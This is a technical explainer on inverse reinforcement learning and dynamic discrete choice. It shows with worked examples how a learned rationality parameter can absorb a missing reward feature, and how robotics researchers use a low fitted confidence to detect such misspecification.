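# How flexible rationality models absorb reward misspecification while improving fit

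## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and what a likelihood measures

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of working out what someone wants from a record of what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, which gives a number to each situation or action, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total. In IRL, the analyst infers the reward function from the behaviour. Economists have worked on nearly the same problem for decades under the name of dynamic discrete choice, trying to infer preferences from workers' choices between job offers or physicians' choices between treatments. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of IRL, a route-preference function with 360 million parameters fitted to 110 million Google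 Maps trips.

The analyst sees a person's choices but not their reward, and so has to assume a rule for how the reward leads to choices. If that rule is wrong, the inferred reward can be wrong too. A flexible rule can also hide a mistake in the reward by fitting the choices well anyway.

### The parts of the model

For a commuter who drives to work each morning, a state is her situation when she makes a choice, which consists of her location, the time and the traffic. An action is something she can do in that state, such as taking the motorway or the side road. Her policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward function R assigns numbers to what she cares about, such as one point for each minute saved.

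Choices have later consequences, so the model also uses Q(s,a), the total reward she can expect if she takes action a in state s and chooses well from then on. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

A planner, or rationality model, takes a reward function and an environment and returns a policy. A perfect planner always picks the action with the highest Q. People do not, so much IRL work assumes a Boltzmann-rational planner instead:

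P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s,a′)), where the sum runs over all actions a′ open to her in s.

The inverse temperature β sets how reliably she picks the better action. If the motorway saves four minutes, its Q is higher by 4. At β = 1 she takes it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98%. The probability falls to 60% at β = 0.1 and 50% at β = 0.

This formula can be derived in two ways. In the economists' version, each option carries a bonus that changes from day to day, drawn at random from a skewed bell curve called the Gumbel distribution. The commuter sees the bonuses and takes the option with the highest total value, but the analyst can't see them, so what the analyst treats as noise is part of what the commuter wants. In the machine-learning version, the commuter randomises on purpose because her objective rewards unpredictability. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*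 (Kang, 2026) proves that the two versions give identical policies once their scales match, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them. Both versions use a "soft" Q that includes future bonuses, though for a one-off choice there is no difference between a soft Q and an ordinary one.

### What the likelihood scores, and what absorption is

The usual measure of fit is the log-likelihood. For n observed choices it is

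L(R, θ) = (1/n) Σ log P(aᵢ | sᵢ; R, θ),

where θ stands for the parameters of the rationality model, which in the simplest case is β alone. The unit is the nat. Zero would mean that the model gave every observed choice a probability of 1, and a coin toss between two options scores −0.693.

R enters this expression only through the policy the planner computes from it. Two pairs (R, θ) that yield the same policy therefore have the same likelihood on any data set, however large. For example, doubling every reward and halving β leaves the Boltzmann formula unchanged. Strictly, a reward has no likelihood of its own, so an analyst measuring how well it fits must either hold θ fixed or maximise over it. The two procedures can give very different answers.

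Absorption is the difference between those answers when the reward is wrong. Hold a wrong reward R fixed. Let θ₀ be the rationality parameters before anyone freed them, and Θ the set of values they may take afterwards, with θ₀ among them. Then

absorption(R) = max over θ in Θ of L(R, θ) − L(R, θ₀).

Suppose the commuter takes the motorway on 60 mornings out of 100. On the other 40 she drops a child at a school on the side road. The drop-off is worth eight points to her, which makes the side road four points better than the motorway on those mornings. The analyst's reward function counts minutes and has no term for the school.

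| Reward function | β | Probability given to what she did | Log-likelihood per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes only | 1 (fixed) | 98% on motorway mornings, 2% on school mornings | −1.618 |
| Minutes only | 0.101 (fitted) | 60% on motorway mornings, 40% on school mornings | −0.673 |
| Minutes and school | 1 (fixed) | 98% every morning | −0.018 |

With β fixed at 1, the wrong reward scores 1.6 nats per choice below the right one. Fitting β as one extra parameter raises the score by 0.945 nats per choice, which closes 59% of the gap. The analyst still believes that the commuter cares only about minutes, and the fitted model wrongly implies that she is careless.

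The gain in fit can never be negative, because θ₀ remains available, and its size does not show that the reward is wrong. A different commuter who cares only about minutes but chooses carelessly would also take the motorway on about 60 mornings in 100 and produce the same gain of 0.945. An analyst who has no record of which were school mornings cannot tell the two commuters apart.

In practice, analysts usually fit R and θ together, so the reward estimate changes too. The definition holds R fixed to isolate the improvement in fit that doesn't come from a better account of what the person wants. How large this improvement can get depends on Θ. It is limited if β is the only parameter, but if the planner can be any function from rewards to policies, then for every reward, some planner fits the data perfectly.

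Conversely, a flexible reward can absorb the effects of observation error, congestion and options that were never open to the traveller, as Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of route-choice models.

### Which rewards count as wrong

An inferred reward can differ from the true one and do no damage. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact criterion. Call two rewards equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order, from best to worst. In a given environment this happens if and only if one can turn the first into the second by combining three kinds of change:

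- Positive rescaling multiplies every reward by the same positive constant.
- Potential shaping picks any function Φ of the state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a whole trajectory these additions cancel in pairs, and only −Φ(s₀) survives, where s₀ is the starting state. Every plan from the same start shifts by the same amount, so their order stays put.
- Redistribution over outcomes moves reward between the possible results of an action and keeps the action's expected reward the same.

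A reward is wrong if it ranks policies differently from the true reward in an environment where someone intends to use it. The minutes-only reward is wrong because it ranks "always take the motorway" above "take the side road on school mornings", and rescaling or shaping cannot fix this. Reward misspecification means that every reward the model can express is wrong.

The criterion also shows how much can be inferred about the reward when the rationality model is correct. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a Boltzmann-rational policy with known β determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution. If β is unknown, the scale of the reward is also undetermined. None of these ambiguities changes which policies are optimal in the environment that produced the data. Flexible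 rationality models therefore have a problem beyond the familiar one that many rewards fit the same behaviour.

But "where the data came from" is a real restriction. A lemma in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses the logarithm of the observed policy, log P(a | s), as the reward. Under the soft version of the Boltzmann model with β = 1, this reward reproduces the behaviour exactly, so it has the same likelihood as the true reward. This works because if every state has a future value of zero, the value of the current state is log Σ exp(log P(a | s)) = log 1 = 0. That calculation does not depend on where the roads lead. If roadworks turn the motorway into a two-hour jam, the log-policy reward wrongly predicts that the commuter will take it as often as before, even though it fit her behaviour on the old roads as well as her true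 reward did.

Similarly, Skalse and colleagues prove that for any action whose consequences differ between the training environment and a new one, a reward that fits the training environment perfectly can imply any expected reward for that action in the new one. The proof requires rewards that depend on the state an action leads to, and simpler kinds of reward allow less variation.

People infer rewards largely to predict behaviour under changed conditions. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied too little for anyone to estimate the effect of a cut directly from past data. Rawat and Rust describe how economists instead estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and computed what the same owners would do under other rates. The economists calculated the likelihood from behaviour under the existing tax, but their advice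 concerned rates that had not been tried. Tran and colleagues likewise argue that a reward that reproduces current traffic may not give a credible forecast for a toll or a road closure.

### Ninety-nine days of boring work

The general argument comes from *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. A reward is a latent variable, meaning a quantity in the model that is not observed in the data. Steinhardt points out that training favours models that predict the observed data well. If some setting of the model matches the true process, a model that predicts well will normally get the latent variables right too, but if no setting does, it may get them wrong. His example is a shopper who prefers cold drinks on warm days, in a data set without temperatures. The fit may move the estimated utilities of the drinks closer together, so that noise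 can change the choice more easily. By the rescaling rule, this amounts to lowering β, as in the commuter's case.

No amount of additional data corrects misspecification. The minutes-only model would score about −0.673 on the commuter's next hundred mornings too. Overfitting, by contrast, happens when a model has too few observations and fits noise. Held-out likelihood, which scores choices that the analyst kept back from fitting, is a good guard against it.

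Steinhardt and Evans apply the argument to IRL in an essay. Someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that models her as enjoying boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A system that models the goal, and how the work leads to it, could be right every day, but small errors in that model are enough to lower its accuracy below 99%.

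The same comparison can be made in nats. If the "enjoys boring work" model gives boring work a 99% probability each day, its average score over the hundred days is −0.056. To beat it, the model with the true goal must give her actual choices a typical probability above 94.6%. If its planner expects her to slack off one day in ten, it scores −0.105, which is worse. Knowing the true goal improves the prediction on only one day, while the planner's error lowers the score on all hundred. Comparing the models by likelihood would therefore reject the right reward because of a fault in its rationality model.

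The essay raises the objection that real behaviour has more detail than its example's "worked" or "did not work". Someone studying for an exam chooses chapters, does practice papers and skips what the exam will not cover. A model in which her goal is to pass the exam should predict these details better than one in which she loves studying, so with detailed enough data the true goal ought to have the higher likelihood.

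Steinhardt and Evans call this reasonable, but answer with a precedent from language modelling. Linguists had good reason to think that sentences have a tree structure, and researchers built models with parse trees. Those models predicted the next word less well than n-gram models, which look only at the last few words. The tree structure mattered in rare constructions but had little effect on the average score.

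The precedent shows only that the objection can fail, not that it usually does. It is also dated, since large neural networks have long since overtaken n-gram models, partly by picking up long-range structure from text. That gives the objection some support where data are plentiful. The outcome in a given case seems to depend on how often the true goal visibly changes behaviour compared with how often the planner errs. In the essay's other worked case, a fitted noise level explains away a procrastinator's delay, which suggests that the planner's errors can easily dominate.

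The two models of the diligent worker make different predictions when her circumstances change. If a short-cut to the goal opens on day 50, she will take it, but the model in which she enjoys the work predicts that she will carry on. Steinhardt therefore proposes judging latent variables by how well they predict across many counterfactual situations, though he concedes that it is unclear how to train for situations nobody has observed.

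According to the joint essay, even this may not be enough. In its example, Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial or expects to relapse whatever he does. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well across a wide range of imagined situations. People who reject that theory rely on what they know about addiction, which they did not learn from Bob's choices.

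## A single learned temperature

The simplest way to make a rationality model more flexible is to estimate β from the person's choices instead of fixing it. Analysts don't know in advance how reliably a particular person picks the better option, and a wrong fixed value causes errors of its own. But β and the reward are hard to tell apart. Part of the difficulty is the choice of units, which a convention settles. The rest comes from things the person wants that the reward function omits, and a convention can't correct for those.

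### High stakes or a steady hand

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, θ·φ(a), where φ(a) lists the features of option a and θ holds the weight the person puts on each. For a one-off choice the Boltzmann formula becomes

P(a) = exp(β θ·φ(a)) / Σ exp(β θ·φ(a′)).

Only the product βθ appears in the likelihood, so for any c > 0 the pair (cθ, β/c) fits any data exactly as well as (θ, β).

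The same holds when choices have later consequences. The soft value of a state is V(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s,a)), where Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected V of the next state. Multiplying every reward by c and dividing β by c multiplies Q and V by c, and both equations still hold. The exponents βQ are unchanged, so the policy is the same in every state.

A β of 1.01 at a tenth of a point per minute would therefore fit the commuter's choices just as well as the fitted β of 0.101 at one point per minute. No record of her driving can show whether she minds delays and chooses carelessly or hardly minds them and chooses more carefully.

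Analysts remove the ambiguity by fixing a scale. Some set β to 1. Others fix the weight on one feature, such as one point per minute saved, or fix the length of the weight vector, ‖θ‖ = √(θ₁² + θ₂² + …), at a constant C. Each choice sets a unit, so the size of an estimated β can't be interpreted until the analyst states which choice she made.

θ is a vector with one coordinate per feature, and normalising sets its length. Since rescaling a reward does no harm, whether the weights are right depends on the vector's direction. If the true weights are (1, 1) and the analyst's reward has only the first feature, her vector lies along the first axis, 45 degrees from the true one, whatever length she gives it.

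### What blind inverse game theory recovers

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) works out a normalisation of this kind for competitive games. The method is "blind" because the analyst does not know the players' temperature τ, which is 1/β. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player picks an action with probability proportional to exp(expected payoff / τ), given the other's equally noisy play. The resulting pair of strategies is a quantal response equilibrium.

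The estimator counts how often each player uses each action and takes the logarithm of each action's frequency relative to a reference action. In equilibrium, this logarithm equals the difference in the two actions' expected features, multiplied by θ/τ. With ten actions per player, this gives 18 linear equations, which the estimator solves for θ/τ by least squares. To separate θ from τ, the analyst supplies the length C of θ. If C is 1 and the solution has length 0.5, then τ is 2.

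Virk and colleagues prove that this determines θ and τ uniquely, provided that the equations are rich enough to fix every weight and the players are not choosing uniformly at random. In simulated games with five features, the errors in both quantities shrank roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of the sample size, as the theory predicts.

They also compared the method with an older one that requires the analyst to know τ. The true τ was 2, the true weights had length 1, and each run had 10,000 samples.

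| Temperature used | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|
| Estimated, with the length of θ given | 0.124 |
| 2 (correct) | 0.140 |
| 1 (wrong) | 0.503 |
| 4 (wrong) | 1.045 |

Virk and colleagues take this as evidence that estimating the temperature τ is necessary. But assuming half or double the true temperature makes the arrow half or twice as long as it should be. For an arrow of length 1, those mistakes alone produce errors of 0.5 and 1.0, which account for nearly all the error in the table. The directions were about as good as with the correct τ. The blind method probably does slightly better than the informed one because it receives the true length as an input.

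A further simulation confirms that the length of θ is an input. Virk and colleagues ran the estimator with values of C from a tenth of the true value to ten times it. The estimated direction of θ stayed accurate throughout, while the estimated temperature changed in proportion to C. The choices therefore determine the direction of the reward and the ratio of stakes to noise, but the absolute temperature depends on the value of C the analyst assumes.

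Their last test is closer to reward misspecification. They withheld one of the five features and measured how far the predicted strategies were from the true ones, and how far the estimated direction was from a target, as the sample grew. Both errors fell, and they conclude that the method can still model the observed behaviour accurately. However, the target was the set of four-feature weights that best approximates the true payoffs, so even a perfect score would leave the fifth feature out of the estimated reward. The simulation drew all five weights from the same distribution, so the missing feature accounted on average for a fifth of the squared length of θ.

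The temperature should absorb some of this loss. If the withheld feature is roughly uncorrelated with the others, the least-squares solution is only about √0.8 times as long as it should be. Dividing the assumed length of 1 by the solution's length then gives a τ of about 2.24 instead of 2. The players would look a little more random than they are because the analyst left out a feature they cared about.

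### A missing feature that looks like carelessness

The effect is larger and easier to follow in a constructed example. A tenant makes many choices between two flats, A and B. Feature x is +1 if A is nearer to her work and −1 if B is. Feature z is +1 if A is quieter and −1 if B is. All four combinations are equally common, so knowing which flat is nearer doesn't help predict which is quieter.

She cares equally about distance and quiet. Her log-odds of taking A, log(P(A)/P(B)), are 2x + 2z. This is Boltzmann choice with a reward difference of x + z and β = 2. When one flat is both nearer and quieter, she takes it 98% of the time. When one is nearer and the other quieter, she takes each half the time.

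The analyst's reward function contains only x. She sees the tenant take the nearer flat in 74% of choices, the average of 98% and 50%. The value of β that yields 74% is log(0.741/0.259), or 1.05.

| Reward function | β | Log-likelihood per choice |
|---|---|---|
| None (chance) | 0 | −0.693 |
| x only | 2 (fixed) | −0.645 |
| x only | 1.05 (learned) | −0.572 |
| x and z | 2 | −0.392 |

Learning β improves fit by 0.073 nats per choice, which closes 29% of the gap to the fit with the correct reward. The whole gain comes from absorbing the misspecification, because the analyst misreads the tenant's wish for quiet as carelessness about distance.

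The learned β improves the average score but does worse on one of the two kinds of choice. When the nearer flat is also the quieter one, the score falls from −0.163 to −0.319, because the model now overestimates how often the tenant makes mistakes. When the two features conflict, the score rises from −1.127 to −0.825, because the model no longer gives her an 88% chance of taking the nearer flat.

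An analyst who never recorded noise levels cannot see this split. The fitted model is perfectly calibrated on her data, since it predicts that the tenant will take the nearer flat 74% of the time, and he does. No prediction rule that uses x alone can score above −0.572, so a test of fit on these data gives no reason to reject the model. A β of 1.05 might still signal a problem, but only to someone who knew that it should have been 2.

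The analyst's mistake depends on her normalisation. With the weight on x fixed at 1, she concludes that the tenant is careless. If she instead fixes β at 2 and leaves the weight free, the weight drops to 0.53 and the log-likelihood is again −0.572. She now concludes that the tenant is careful but only about half as interested in living near work. If she reads the noise as economists do, she concludes that the tenant has other, unrecorded wants. That is correct here, but the fit doesn't show what they are.

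The mistake leads to wrong predictions when conditions change. Suppose a landlord soundproofs every flat, so that z is always 0. The tenant will now take the nearer flat 88% of the time. The fitted model still predicts 74%, because it treats randomness that came from variation in noise as a fixed trait of the tenant.

### Why leaving out an independent feature shrinks the weights

Econometricians have known the general result behind the example for decades, and they usually cite *Specification Error in Probit Models* (Yatchew and Griliches, 1985) for it. *Robustness of Logit Analysis* (Cramer, 2006) retraces the derivation and extends it by simulation. A logit model is the two-option Boltzmann model, and a probit model is the same except that its noise follows a normal distribution.

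Suppose someone picks option A whenever β₁x + β₂z + ε is above zero, where ε is noise and β₁ and β₂ are the weights on x and z, with the scale of choice already included. Multiplying the sum by a positive number does not change its sign, so this model also has a scale ambiguity. Statisticians resolve it by fixing the standard deviation of the noise at a constant C, which is 1 for probit and π/√3 (about 1.81) for logit.

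If the analyst leaves out z, the term β₂z joins the noise. As long as x and z are uncorrelated, the variance of the noise rises from C² to C² + β₂² var(z). The convention then shrinks everything until the noise has standard deviation C again, and the weight on x shrinks by the factor

λ = 1 / √(1 + β₂² var(z) / C²).

For probit, the shrinkage factor simplifies to 1/√(1 + β₂² var(z)), which is exact when z is normally distributed, because the sum of two independent normal variables is also normal. This shrinkage doesn't occur in ordinary linear regression, where omitting an uncorrelated variable leaves the other coefficients unbiased. If an analyst fixes the weight on x at 1 and learns β, the same shrinkage appears as a lower β.

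For logit, the formula is an approximation. Cramer simulated sets of 3,000 choices with two independent features, for which the formula gives a shrinkage factor of 0.70. Over 100 repetitions, the average factor was 0.665 when the omitted feature was normally distributed and between 0.679 and 0.691 for four other distributions. It was lower, at 0.605, when the omitted feature took two values with equal frequency, as the tenant's z does. The formula gives 0.67 for her case, which would put β at 1.34, but the true factor is 0.53.

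Cramer also reports that, in one run, dropping the second feature lowered the log-likelihood from −1,198.58 to −1,747.86, or from −0.400 to −0.583 per choice. The estimated weight on the remaining feature fell from 0.96 to 0.67.

For some purposes the shrinkage is harmless or even useful. Cramer measured the average effect across the sample of a small change in x on the probability of choosing A. In the repeated runs with a normal omitted feature, the full model and the curtailed model both gave 0.129. The lower weight on x directly reduces its effect, but it also pulls predicted probabilities towards one half, where a given change in x has more effect, and these two changes cancel. A marketing department can therefore use the curtailed model to predict how a price cut would change sales in the same population.

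Omitting an independent feature also approximately preserves the relative sizes of the remaining weights. If the tenant's reward had included rent and floor space as well as distance, learning β would have kept the relative weights of those three about right and missed only the preference for quiet. This is a fair argument for learning β, but it depends on the omitted feature being independent of the others. If quiet flats tend to be expensive, the estimated weight on rent absorbs part of the tenant's preference for quiet, which changes the relative weights of the known features.

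### Nine days of putting it off

In these examples the reward was misspecified. A learned β will also absorb errors in the planner, and the reward estimate can be just as inaccurate. Steinhardt and Evans show this by simulating a procrastinator named Alice.

Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works or waits. Waiting gives her a reward of 0, and working gives her −1. If she works, she later receives a reward R, minus a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. After the ninth day she can no longer earn R. The analyst knows the reward of −1 for working, which fixes the scale, and wants to infer R. If R is greater than 1, Alice cares enough about the task to make the tedium worthwhile.

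She waits for eight days and works on the ninth. A perfect planner would instead work on day 1 if R exceeded the cost, to avoid the penalty for delay, and otherwise would not work at all.

Steinhardt and Evans first fit a model they call "Optimal", in which Alice plans perfectly apart from Boltzmann noise of unknown size. They use Bayesian inference to update a joint probability distribution over R and the noise level after each day's choice. After Alice has waited for six days, the model assigns a very high probability to R being less than 1. An analyst who stopped there would confidently report that Alice does not care about the task.

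Alice works on the ninth day. No value of R makes eight days of waiting followed by work a sensible plan, so the model fits the whole sequence with a high level of noise, and the estimate of R returns to roughly where it stood before the first day.

The posterior returns to the prior because random behaviour carries no information about rewards. At β = 0, Alice is equally likely to work or wait each time, so her nine choices have probability 1/512 whatever R is. For a single choice between two options, the standard measure of how much the choice reveals about the difference in their values is β²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of taking one of them. When p is near one half, cutting β from 1 to 0.1 makes each choice about a hundred times less informative. As the days passed, the "Optimal" model's inference went from confidently wrong to uninformative, and the model never inferred that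 Alice cares.

Their alternative, the "Possibly Discounting" model, allows Alice to be either a noisy perfect planner or a hyperbolic discounter. A hyperbolic discounter divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + kd, where k sets the strength of the discounting (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*). At k = 1, she prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to her today. She also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when day 30 arrives, she prefers the $100.

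A constructed example shows how this accounts for Alice's choices. Let k = 1 and R = 2.5, let the reward arrive a day after the work, and ignore the tiny penalty. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to her. Working tomorrow is worth more, −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, because a day's delay halves the weight she gives to the effort but reduces the value of the reward by only a third. So she waits, intending to work tomorrow, and reasons the same way the next morning. The ninth day is her last chance, and she works because 0.25 is better than nothing. The model reproduces all nine choices without any noise, while assuming that she values the task two and a half times as much as she dislikes the work.

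In the simulation, the "Possibly Discounting" model never assigned high probability to Alice not caring about the task. Steinhardt and Evans note that the difference between the two models would grow with a longer deadline. The simulation does not prove that discounting is the right explanation, because someone indifferent to the task whose supervisor threatened her on the ninth morning would behave the same way. The richer model does better here because procrastination is a familiar human failing and the analyst thought to include it.

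Evans and colleagues find a similar contrast in a simulated town with a vegetarian café and a chain of doughnut shops. Across three trips, a person ends up at a doughnut shop twice and at the café once. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts and attributes the café trip to noise, so its predictions of her future choices are vague. A model that allows for temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. That is only modestly better than even, and it rose when Evans and colleagues made high noise less likely in the prior.

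## When low inferred rationality reveals a missing reward feature

A tenant who also wants quiet looks careless to an analyst whose reward function contains only distance. Because leaving out a feature can lower the fitted β in this way, a low fitted β may be a sign that a feature is missing. Roboticists at Berkeley turned this inference into a test for missing features. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applied the test to a robot arm that people correct by pushing it. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the test to full demonstrations and called the fitted β "situational confidence".

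### A detour round a coffee spill

The idea came from collision avoidance. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, built a planner for a small quadcopter that shares a room with a walking person. It models her as heading for a known goal by the most direct route, with Boltzmann noise, and at each time step it updates a probability distribution over about ten values of β. Fisac and colleagues call β "model confidence" rather than rationality, because a low value may only mean that the model lacks whatever explains her path. They also let β change over time, so older observations count for less.

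They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated the quadcopter flying around them with β fixed at 0.05, fixed at 10, or inferred. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three versions did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that was missing from the robot's map, the version with inferred β kept farther away from them and still reached its own goal sooner. When people walked to a goal missing from the model, that version kept about as far from them as the other two did and reached its own goal several seconds sooner.

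Absorption helps here because the quadcopter doesn't need to know the reason for the detour. A lower β spreads the predictions over more of the floor, so the planner leaves more room. Research on this problem continues, for example in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026). A household robot that has to learn what someone wants has a harder task, since it can't learn from vaguer predictions how to carry that person's cup.

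### Nineteen rewards and nine levels of confidence

In the 2020 experiments, a robot arm moves a cup from a shelf to a table. Its model of what the person wants has three features, efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop, whose weights form the vector θ. Bobu and colleagues fix the length of θ at 1 so that values of β are comparable across θ. Each weight can be 0, 0.5 or 1 before this rescaling, which leaves 19 distinct vectors. β can take nine values from 0.01 to 100. The robot starts with equal belief in all 171 pairs of θ and β.

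After a demonstration x, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(θ, β) = P(x | θ, β) b(θ, β) / Σ P(x | θ̄, β̄) b(θ̄, β̄), where the sum runs over all 171 pairs (θ̄, β̄) and

P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β θ·Φ(x)) / Σ exp(−β θ·Φ(x̄)).

Φ(x) adds up the features along the path x. The minus sign appears because the features are costs, such as the total distance from the table. The second sum should run over every path x̄ the arm could take. Bobu and colleagues approximate it with 1,500 paths, each optimal for some random θ, and they admit they can't justify this sample theoretically.

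The robot raises a flag if

arg max over β of b′(β | θ) < ε for every θ.

The test finds the most probable rationality β for each of the 19 rewards separately and flags a missing feature only if every value is below a threshold ε. Bobu and colleagues suggest setting ε with a few simulated demonstrations.

For a fixed θ, the log-likelihood of one demonstration is a concave function of β. Its slope at β = 0 is the average cost of the 1,500 sampled paths minus the cost of the demonstration, so the best-fitting β is the lowest available if the demonstration's cost is above average, and greater than zero if it is below average. In the second case, β increases as the demonstration's cost approaches that of the lowest-cost path. A flag therefore means that the demonstration's cost is about average or higher under every reward the robot can express. The belief over θ then falls back towards the prior,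 as it did for Alice's nine days of procrastination.

Three demonstrations illustrate the range:

| Demonstration | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|
| Computed path that is optimal for staying close to the table | Concentrated on the correct θ and the highest β |
| A real person's attempt at the same thing | Correct θ, moderately high β, more spread out |
| Computed path that is optimal for staying away from the person's body, a feature the robot lacks | Spread over all θ, at the lowest values of β |

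The third demonstration contains no mistakes at all. Its low β comes entirely from the missing feature.

Bobu and colleagues then recruited 12 people to guide the arm by hand. When the researchers asked participants to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β on the correct θ. When the researchers asked participants to keep the cup away from their own bodies, β was low for every θ, both for the single demonstration the researchers examined and for all 12 together.

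### Measuring wasted effort in a push

Corrections need a quicker calculation, because the robot has to respond while the person is still pushing. Bobu and colleagues measure wasted effort instead of updating the joint belief. The program works out how a push u changes the features in the robot's model, and then finds the gentlest push u* that would have changed them by the same amount. The estimate is

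β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of the push, which is seven for an arm with seven joints. If the squared effort is 10 and the gentlest equivalent is 9, β̂ is 3.5. If the gentlest equivalent is 3, β̂ is 0.5. Someone who pushes the arm sideways, away from her body, may lower it slightly as well. If height above the table is the robot's only feature, a light downward push would have had the same effect, so most of her effort looks wasted and β̂ is low.

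To test this, the researchers asked 12 people to correct one of three things: the cup's height above the table, its distance from the person, or its angle. The robot did not learn during the session. Afterwards, they computed β̂ for each push several times, giving the robot some features and withholding others. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the feature the person meant to correct (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). It was close to 0 for withheld features but varied widely for known ones, apparently because some people corrected them more skilfully than others. The test compares averages, so it doesn't show how often the method would misjudge a single push.

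Even pushes meant to correct a withheld feature noticeably changed the known features, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things nobody intended to teach it.

A later study with 12 participants measured this harm directly. Participants pushed a robot arm to correct it when it carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the robot's model lacked the relevant feature. One version of the robot learned fully from every push, and the other learned less when β̂ was low. The study compared their regret, the difference in features between the desired path and the robot's path. The version that learned less at low β̂ had lower regret when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), and the two versions did not differ significantly when it was present (p = 0.9991).

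Participants also reported less unintended learning from the cautious robot (p = 0.0046), but they didn't rate it better at completing the task (p = 0.35) or at understanding what they wanted (p = 0.46). This is about what one would expect, because the method can stop a push about the cup's angle from changing the arm's height, but the robot still has no way to represent the angle.

### Careless people set off the same alarm

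A careless person who considers only distance can have the same fitted β as the tenant who also wants quiet. An analyst therefore needs a baseline before treating a low β as evidence of a missing feature. The baseline is the β fitted to people's choices on this kind of task when the reward function is right.

The robot experiments show how much that baseline can vary. A single good demonstration of avoiding the laptop gave a peak at β = 100, but the 12 demonstrations together, including two in which participants brought the cup too close to the laptop, gave a peak at about 1. The robot had the right feature throughout, so any threshold between 1 and 100 would have falsely indicated a missing feature.

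Keeping the cup close to the table caused a different problem. The feature adds up the distance from the table along the whole path, so the optimal path drops at once to just above the table and stays there. Most people lowered the cup gradually. As a result, θ was unclear from a single demonstration, although all 12 together did identify the right value. Bobu and colleagues concede that their method can't distinguish a wrong set of rewards from a wrong model of how people act on them.

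For corrections, the experimenters built a baseline from data. They had told each participant what to correct, so they could label each push according to whether the robot had the relevant feature. They fitted one distribution of β̂ to each group, then used both distributions to estimate the probability that a new push concerned a known feature. The calculation assumes even odds at the start, which can greatly affect the result. If a particular β̂ is three times as likely when the feature is missing, even starting odds give a 75% probability that the feature is missing. If only one push in ten concerns a missing feature, the probability is 25%. The baseline also assumes that the robot's eventual users push about as skilfully as the participants did.

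### The alarm that stays silent

The opposite error is harder to notice. In another set of demonstrations, the 12 participants again kept the cup away from their bodies, but from a different starting position. Some of their paths happened to stay clear of the laptop too. From one of these, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. From paths that ignored the laptop, it correctly inferred a low β for every θ. When all 12 participants' demonstrations were combined, its confidence was low overall but slightly higher for the laptop.

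The tenant's example can show how strong this effect is. Her log-odds of taking flat A are still 2x + 2z, where x encodes which flat is nearer and z which is quieter, but the nearer flat is now also the quieter one in 90% of her choices. With the same choice probabilities, she takes the nearer flat in 0.9 × 98.2% + 0.1 × 50% = 93.4% of choices, so fitting a reward that contains only x gives β = log(0.934/0.066) = 2.65.

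| Reward function | β | Log-likelihood per choice |
|---|---|---|
| x only | 2 (fixed) | −0.259 |
| x only | 2.65 (learned) | −0.244 |
| x and z | 2 | −0.150 |

The true β is 2 when each feature has a weight of 1, so the fitted β of 2.65 makes the tenant look more rational than she is. An analyst whose baseline came from people with the same interest in distance and no interest in quiet would expect a β of 2 and see no cause for concern. The comparison depends on how the weights are scaled. If the true weight vector has length 1, as in the robot experiments, each weight is 0.71 and the true β is 2.83. The fitted 2.65 is then 6% too low, whereas the 1.05 from the example with independent features is 63% too low. A threshold strict enough to detect a 6% drop would flag almost anyone who was slightly careless.

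The fitted β depends on how often the two features agree. It is 1.05 if they agree half the time, exactly 2 if they agree 79% of the time, and 4 if they always agree. The missing feature is visible only in the 10% of choices where x and z disagree. In those choices, the model predicts that the tenant will take the nearer flat 93% of the time, but she takes it only 50% of the time. Without a record of noise levels, the analyst can't identify those choices.

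A high β also makes the eventual error worse. If the tenant moves to a city where quiet flats are no more likely than noisy ones to be near her work, she will take the nearer flat 74% of the time, but the model will still predict 93%. The analyst who worked with independent features and saw the low β would have correctly predicted 74%.

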